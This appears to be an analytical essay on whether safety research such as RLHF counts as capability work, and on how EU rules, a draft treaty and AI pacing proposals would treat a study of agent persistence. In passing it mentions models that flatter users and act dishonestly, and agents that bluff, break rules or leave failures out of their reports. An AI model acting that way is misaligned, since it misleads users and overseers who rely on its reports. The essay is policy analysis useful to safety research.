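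Christiano had expected the methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He concedes that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude, which meant this safety work had to wait for much larger models. He calls this the most compelling argument against his work having mattered, since safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at smaller scale.

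The calculation also treats all safety work alike. Christiano expects most of the effective work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so a month lost in 2018 would matter less to him than a month lost near that point. Efforts such as legislation probably gain nothing from better RLHF, so for them g is close to zero and any speed-up is a loss.

The estimate for RLHF may leave out a larger effect. Christiano thinks the better case against his team is that safety-minded people were training language models at all. Dario Amodei, who led a safety team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has since said that they scaled models up because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. A colleague recalled that they also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take safety seriously. If wanting to test a safety method helped cause the scaling of language models, then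 s is much larger than the value of RLHF as a technique would suggest. But companies had many other reasons to build bigger models, so T might again be short.

Much of the recent gain from post-training comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which doesn't need human preferences. Nobody has measured how much the earlier work on RLHF helped developers reach that point, either.

### Intention, content and effect

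People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they judge research by different criteria. One is the researcher's intention. By that criterion, RLHF was safety work when Christiano did it, and so is any study of persistence by a team that only wants to know why agents give up. But outsiders can't easily check a researcher's intention, and anyone who reads the results can use them for other purposes.

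Another criterion is whether a reader could use the finding to make a model do more. RLHF clearly meets it, because it is a method for training models towards goals that are hard to specify. Du and colleagues found that a model's internal separation of true from false statements persists through post-training, which is much less useful to someone who wants a stronger model.

The third is the likely effect, which depends on what other people already know and would do anyway. Publishing a method again makes no difference if every company already has it, but an event can speed up progress without revealing any method. Christiano guesses that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by weeks, and that his years of research on the underlying technique brought it forward by days.

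Whether research counts as capability work here depends on its main or foreseeable effect, so it matters what people could have known at the time. Habryka says he had argued for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercialisation, and that the people he argued with mostly denied it. He recalls Christiano reasoning that if this were true, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on RLHF, though he says he might be misremembering. If his account is right, at least some people foresaw the effect, and the research was partly capability work despite its purpose.

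Nielsen prefers to ask whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. RLHF would fail this test even if it had not brought AGI forward at all.

### Ngo's alternative to sorting by impact

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks effects are a poor basis for classifying research. Important discoveries connect distant subjects, often in ways nobody foresees. For example, astronomers who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. RLHF makes models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods that reveal what happens inside a model can also draw more capable behaviour out of it.

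Even when researchers can predict the effects, they disagree about which are good, because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Ngo adds that most machine learning research belongs in neither category, since it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far.

He proposes two questions about the research itself. The first is whether it deals with a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. The second is whether it tries to make something work or to understand it scientifically, preferably by studying the cognition behind behaviour. He places some existing fields on a grid, roughly as follows.

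| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Robustness against attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimisation | Helping people oversee AI | Controlling AI that may be misaligned |
| Science of cognition | Interpretability based on concepts | Interpretability based on mechanisms | Theory of ideal agents |

Ngo counts research near the bottom right as alignment research and research near the top left as capabilities research. RLHF is engineering with some concern for bad behaviour, so it is closer to the capabilities end, regardless of what its inventors intended.

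The grid would separate two studies of how persistence, a mixed trait, works, while a classification by trait would put them together. Training agents on longer demonstrations so that they finish more jobs is engineering for the average case. Finding out what happens inside a persistent agent when it decides to break a rule would be near the opposite corner of the grid.

Ngo's grid is more practical than guessing at consequences when choosing what safety researchers should work on, but it is less useful for deciding what is harmless. It moves the study of reasoning habits by Gandhi and colleagues away from the capabilities corner because the study's aim is understanding, but a developer could still use its recipe. Ngo acknowledges that most work on understanding optimisers will probably help people design better optimisers.

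### Safety methods that companies want

Some alignment researchers see the commercial success of RLHF as an advantage. They hope for safety methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning methods that also make models perform better, so that companies adopt them without being asked. They argue that the enormous financial pressure towards stronger AI works against safety methods that make models worse, whereas a method that improves performance can replace other ways to get the same gain, including ones that do nothing for safety.

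The people who made this case had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and a significant majority did not think that progress in capabilities and progress in alignment were incompatible. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities. Supporters of the idea want methods in which the safety property itself improves capabilities, ideally so much that no competitor could do without the improvement. They don't welcome every improvement that comes out of safety research.

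RLHF is their main example. After tuning, GPT-4 was both safer and far more useful than the base model, which would be unexpected if the alignment tax were positive. One critic objected that raters reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and only the first makes a model more useful. A company that told its raters to ignore harm would probably lose nothing in capability. If so, the part of RLHF that prevents harm still carries an alignment tax, which is offset by the gains from rewarding helpfulness.

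The proponents also relied on thin evidence when they cited o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to argue that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both performance and resistance to misuse. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way.

A more basic objection is that "alignment tax" has several meanings. Alignment work may make today's models more useful on average, even if a safe version of a much more powerful future AI remains harder to build than an unsafe one. The proponents agreed that a negative tax for today's models doesn't guarantee a negative tax for that future AI. RLHF can only be evidence about the tax for today's models.

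Companies have more reason to train some of the mixed traits than others. Training agents to remember their instructions for longer probably helps with long jobs too, so companies have an obvious reason to do it. They have less reason to train a model to say "I don't know" while most benchmarks give no credit for it. A method can also spread because it raises performance, even if its safety benefit is small, so adoption alone doesn't show that it made anyone safer.

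### Speeding up the abilities that safety research needs

A related proposal is to deliberately improve certain capabilities that would help AI systems do safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to become able to take over all safety work earlier relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities, because they think handing over the work is safer while models are less capable. They would also like to avoid making those dangerous abilities arrive sooner, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

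Suppose that, without a particular project, AI would be able to take over safety research in 36 months and do something very dangerous in 30. If the project brings the first date forward by ten months and the second by two, AI will be able to take over safety research in 26 months, two months before the danger arrives. But if the same weaknesses hold back both abilities, the project might bring both dates forward by ten months, to 26 and 20. The danger would still arrive six months before AI could take over safety research, and everyone would have ten months less to prepare.

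A 2026 post on LessWrong argues that the second outcome is a serious risk. Models are bad at safety research partly because they reason poorly about messy questions with no checkable answer, and this weakness also limits them in AI research generally. The post also questions whether skill is the main obstacle to handing over safety work, since people would have to trust the AI that did it, and current models still flatter users and act dishonestly. Because skill will probably improve as models get stronger, the post favors work on making them trustworthy. It responds to a family of such proposals and does not address Greenblatt and Stastny's detailed safeguards.

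The post's most relevant claim for the mixed traits is that eliciting an existing ability can turn out to be a general breakthrough. It says that asking a model to "think step by step", which looks harmless, helped lead to reasoning models. A technique for drawing out better philosophical argument might likewise draw out better research of every kind.

The history is less direct than this suggests. The prompt showed that writing out intermediate steps improves answers, but today's reasoning models also required reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Still, the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues support the general worry. Backtracking helped Llama mainly in later training, so a test right after they taught it to backtrack could have missed most of the benefit.

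The post's author would change position if shown narrow abilities that had improved in language models without a more general mechanism behind them. The constraint training by Pyatkin and colleagues may be an example, since it improved obedience but not maths. But it relied on rewards that a program checks, which developers also use to improve maths and programming. Whether it counts therefore depends on whether one judges the trained model, which improved narrowly, or the technique, which has broader uses.

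Some people who want to accelerate these abilities reply that outsiders are unlikely to advance the state of the art, since companies already spend so much on it. The author finds this hard to reconcile with their other beliefs. If the research is tractable and companies have neglected it, and if the abilities overlap with those needed for AI research, then it could also advance AI research. The author thinks other projects look equally promising and less risky, but doesn't claim that these ones are certain to do more harm than good. Teams that go ahead should invite criticism beforehand, in public where that is safe, and decide in advance how to handle any dangerous findings.

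## How do rules and proposals to slow AI treat this research?

Researchers can disagree about whether a study is capability work, but a law or treaty to slow AI needs a single answer, because an official may have to decide whether the study can go ahead. The European Union's code of practice names some of the mixed traits but doesn't restrict research into them. The main proposals for slowing AI would delay or restrict some research based on its purpose or its effect on capabilities, which leaves open whether they cover research into these traits.

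The study of demonstration length and persistence is a useful test case. It first found that agents trained on longer demonstrations persist more, then used that finding to train a stronger agent.

### Two lists in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code or in some other way. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists 14 kinds of capability and ten kinds of propensity as possible sources of large-scale risk. It classes long-horizon planning as a capability, and hallucination and "lack of performance reliability" as propensities.

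Neither list includes calibration or persistence by name. But the lists only give examples, and each of the four traits resembles at least one entry. The matches below are inferences from the wording.

| Trait | Nearest capability | Nearest propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | Misalignment with human intent |
| Calibration | Reasoning about itself | Lack of performance reliability |
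| Honesty about uncertainty | Deceiving people | Hallucinating or producing misinformation |
| Persistence | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning | Lack of performance reliability if too weak; "goal-pursuing" if too strong |

Persistence fits both the list of propensities and the list of capabilities. If the payroll agent stops at the fortieth step, it performs unreliably, which is a propensity, and if it finishes, it operates autonomously, which is a capability. Deception is explicitly on both lists, as something a model can do and something it tends to do.

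The overlap does little harm because the code treats the two lists alike, so moving persistence from one to the other would change nothing. A company has to consider risks from both. It can treat a model as no riskier than one it has already assessed only if, among other things, it knows of no difference in capabilities or propensities that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse.

The safety chapter even gives companies a reason to study persistence, because it requires them to draw out a model's full capabilities when they test it for dangers, for instance by fine-tuning and prompting. A model that could carry out a cyberattack but gives up at the first error would look safer than it is. A tester who knew how to make agents persist could avoid underestimating the danger.

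Most researchers fall outside these rules. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A university team could repeat the persistence study on a small open model without following the chapter. A company with these duties could run it too, but if it used the method on its own advanced models, it would have to assess their risks.

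### A treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴.

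The persistence study would fall far below both limits. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The study used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 59,000 demonstrations of at most 16,000 tokens each, so one pass through the data took at most

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (59,000 × 16,000) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

The researchers could have made over 200 such passes before they reached the lower limit. (This counts only the study's own training, not the computing power that went into the model they started with.)

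Limits on computing power therefore can't control this kind of research, and Scher and colleagues would restrict it directly. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²² just over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without approval. They worry especially about sudden advances, such as a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning.

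Article VIII of the draft defines restricted research to include improvements in training general-purpose AI that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing power required. The definition also covers some work on chips and on training that could escape monitoring. The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it doesn't advance general abilities. It has no exemption for safety research, and it doesn't mention any of the four traits.

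By that wording, the persistence study would probably be allowed, since its gains were modest and its model was small. The notes on the article are broader. They describe research as restricted if it "advances AI capabilities or performance", and call for a ban on anything that might increase capabilities or make training more efficient, including advances in post-training. The second half of the persistence study clearly fits that description, and the first half might too, since it showed developers which length of demonstration works best.

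The draft gives the decision to an international research office, which would class restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the office review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII gives no criteria for choosing between the two classes, so a team studying persistence would have to ask the office, which could answer researchers' questions and change the boundary.

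### Proposals to pace development

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to pace "automated AI development" but doesn't propose any restriction yet. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the request is to prepare, not to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

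It is therefore unclear whether the letter covers the persistence study. The word "automated" suggests that the signatories are mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research. If so, a future rule might cover the study when a team of AI agents runs it but not when people do.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the extra time for better operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. Research into why agents bluff or break rules would fit at least one of these priorities, so it could be part of the work the slowdown is meant to allow, even if some of its findings also help developers build stronger agents.

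*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined five principles for legislation, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a frontier model that is significantly more capable. During that time, the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports an exception for safety work.

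This rule limits which models may help with research but doesn't limit the subject of the research. People could run the persistence study at any time with help from older models. Even a brand-new model could apparently help if the results went only into a small model like the one in the study, because that isn't a frontier model. The rule would apply if the new model wrote demonstrations to make the company's next flagship model more persistent.

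Anthropic is trying out a shorter version with slightly different wording. For 14 days, the company won't apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This covers models of any size, but only research with that aim. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), Anthropic will still use the new model for safety and security research during that period if it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

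Suppose two teams at the company want to use the new model to run the same experiment on demonstration length, one to learn why agents give up and the other to build agents that finish more jobs. The first team could start at once, while the second would have to wait two weeks, although both would get the same results. Anthropic's wording relies on intention, while the proposed law is closer to judging by effect. People apply both criteria to RLHF.

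The wait is short in either case. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, calculates that if an uncontrollable model is six generations away, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain only 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports what is in effect Amodei's reply, that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

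Another of the principles could affect training for persistence more. An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or use of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for these thresholds. Training for persistence could push a model over a threshold if the agency measured capability by the length of tasks a model can complete, but it might have no measurable effect if the agency used single exam questions.

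Bills in the US Congress also mostly target companies and systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. A small agent that has learned to repair a Fortran program falls far short of both standards.

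### The persistence study under each text

The table lists the two halves of the study separately. Its entries for the draft treaty depend on whether one follows the article or the notes.

| Text | Learning how demonstration length affects persistence | Using the result to train a stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Allowed | Allowed, but a company with duties under the code must assess its advanced models |
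| Draft treaty, Article VIII | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, because the gain is modest |
| Draft treaty, notes | Unclear | Restricted |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Undefined | Undefined |
| Amodei's proposed law | Allowed | Allowed, but a new frontier model can't help if the result is for another frontier model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Allowed, and the new model can help if the aim is safety | Allowed, but the new model can't help |

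Anthropic's other measures would also let the study go ahead. The company has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, but Mynavi News reports that small-scale internal research continues. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before using significant algorithmic advances in training, Anthropic now assesses their safety and how easily people can monitor the results. This check would apply to the new way of training persistent agents, if Anthropic considered it significant, but not to the experiment that led to it.

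### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that companies could evade a narrow one by relabelling their work. A company that wanted stronger agents could accurately describe the persistence study as reliability research. If the rule were based on aims, the company would also know its own aims better than anyone else did.

Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its own separate one. Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and records could catch some relabelling, but they would still need a definition to apply.

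Small gains also add up. A rule that covers only significant advances might exempt every study that cuts training time by 23%, as one version of the persistence team's method did. Four such cuts would leave 0.77⁴, or about 35%, of the original training time, a reduction nearly as large as the yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues fear. The persistence team's savings came from fine-tuning one small model, so they may not carry over to larger models or combine with other savings. But a regulator who looked at one study at a time would have trouble seeing the total.

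A broad definition, however, would stop much safety work. A ban on research that might increase capabilities could cover training a model to state its confidence, since the same training can improve its forecasts. It could also cover training agents to remember a user's restrictions for longer, which OpenAI found made its long-running model safer. It could even cover a study of why agents leave failures out of their reports, since the findings might show how to make agents fix them.

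This is a particular problem for Scher and colleagues, because one condition they suggest for lifting their treaty's restrictions is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems. Researchers can't build that record without learning how training shapes what models do. The controlled class partly addresses this, since governments could let such research continue under supervision.

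Supervision could still drive people away from studying mixed traits. The draft provides for penalties, interviews with researchers in neighbouring fields, and checks on where they work. It also allows for auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research, as much of the work on mixed traits is. A young researcher would have good reason to choose a topic far from restricted research over studying persistence.

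Both arguments have merit, but their strength varies across the four traits. Companies have the most reason to relabel capability work as safety research when it concerns persistence and instruction following, because they profit directly from better performance on those traits. They gain less by passing off capability work as research on admitting ignorance, so a broad definition would prevent less evasion there and restrict more safety research.

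### Deciding what to publish

Researchers also have to decide what to share when no law tells them. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that whether to publish a study of models' internal workings depends on how much its findings help alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

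Scher and colleagues would require part of this. Their draft would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. They cite a voluntary precedent from 1975, when biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to do certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. According to Mathur, Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. But Amodei says that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer partly by publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt. If a method made agents both safer and more capable, the company would have reasons both to publish it and to keep it secret.

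Advice to withhold only the dangerous part of a study is easiest to follow when the method can be separated from the findings. A team that learned why models bluff could publish the explanation with little downside. The persistence team could have published the first half of its study and kept its new training method private, but any developer could have acted on that half the same day by training on longer demonstrations.
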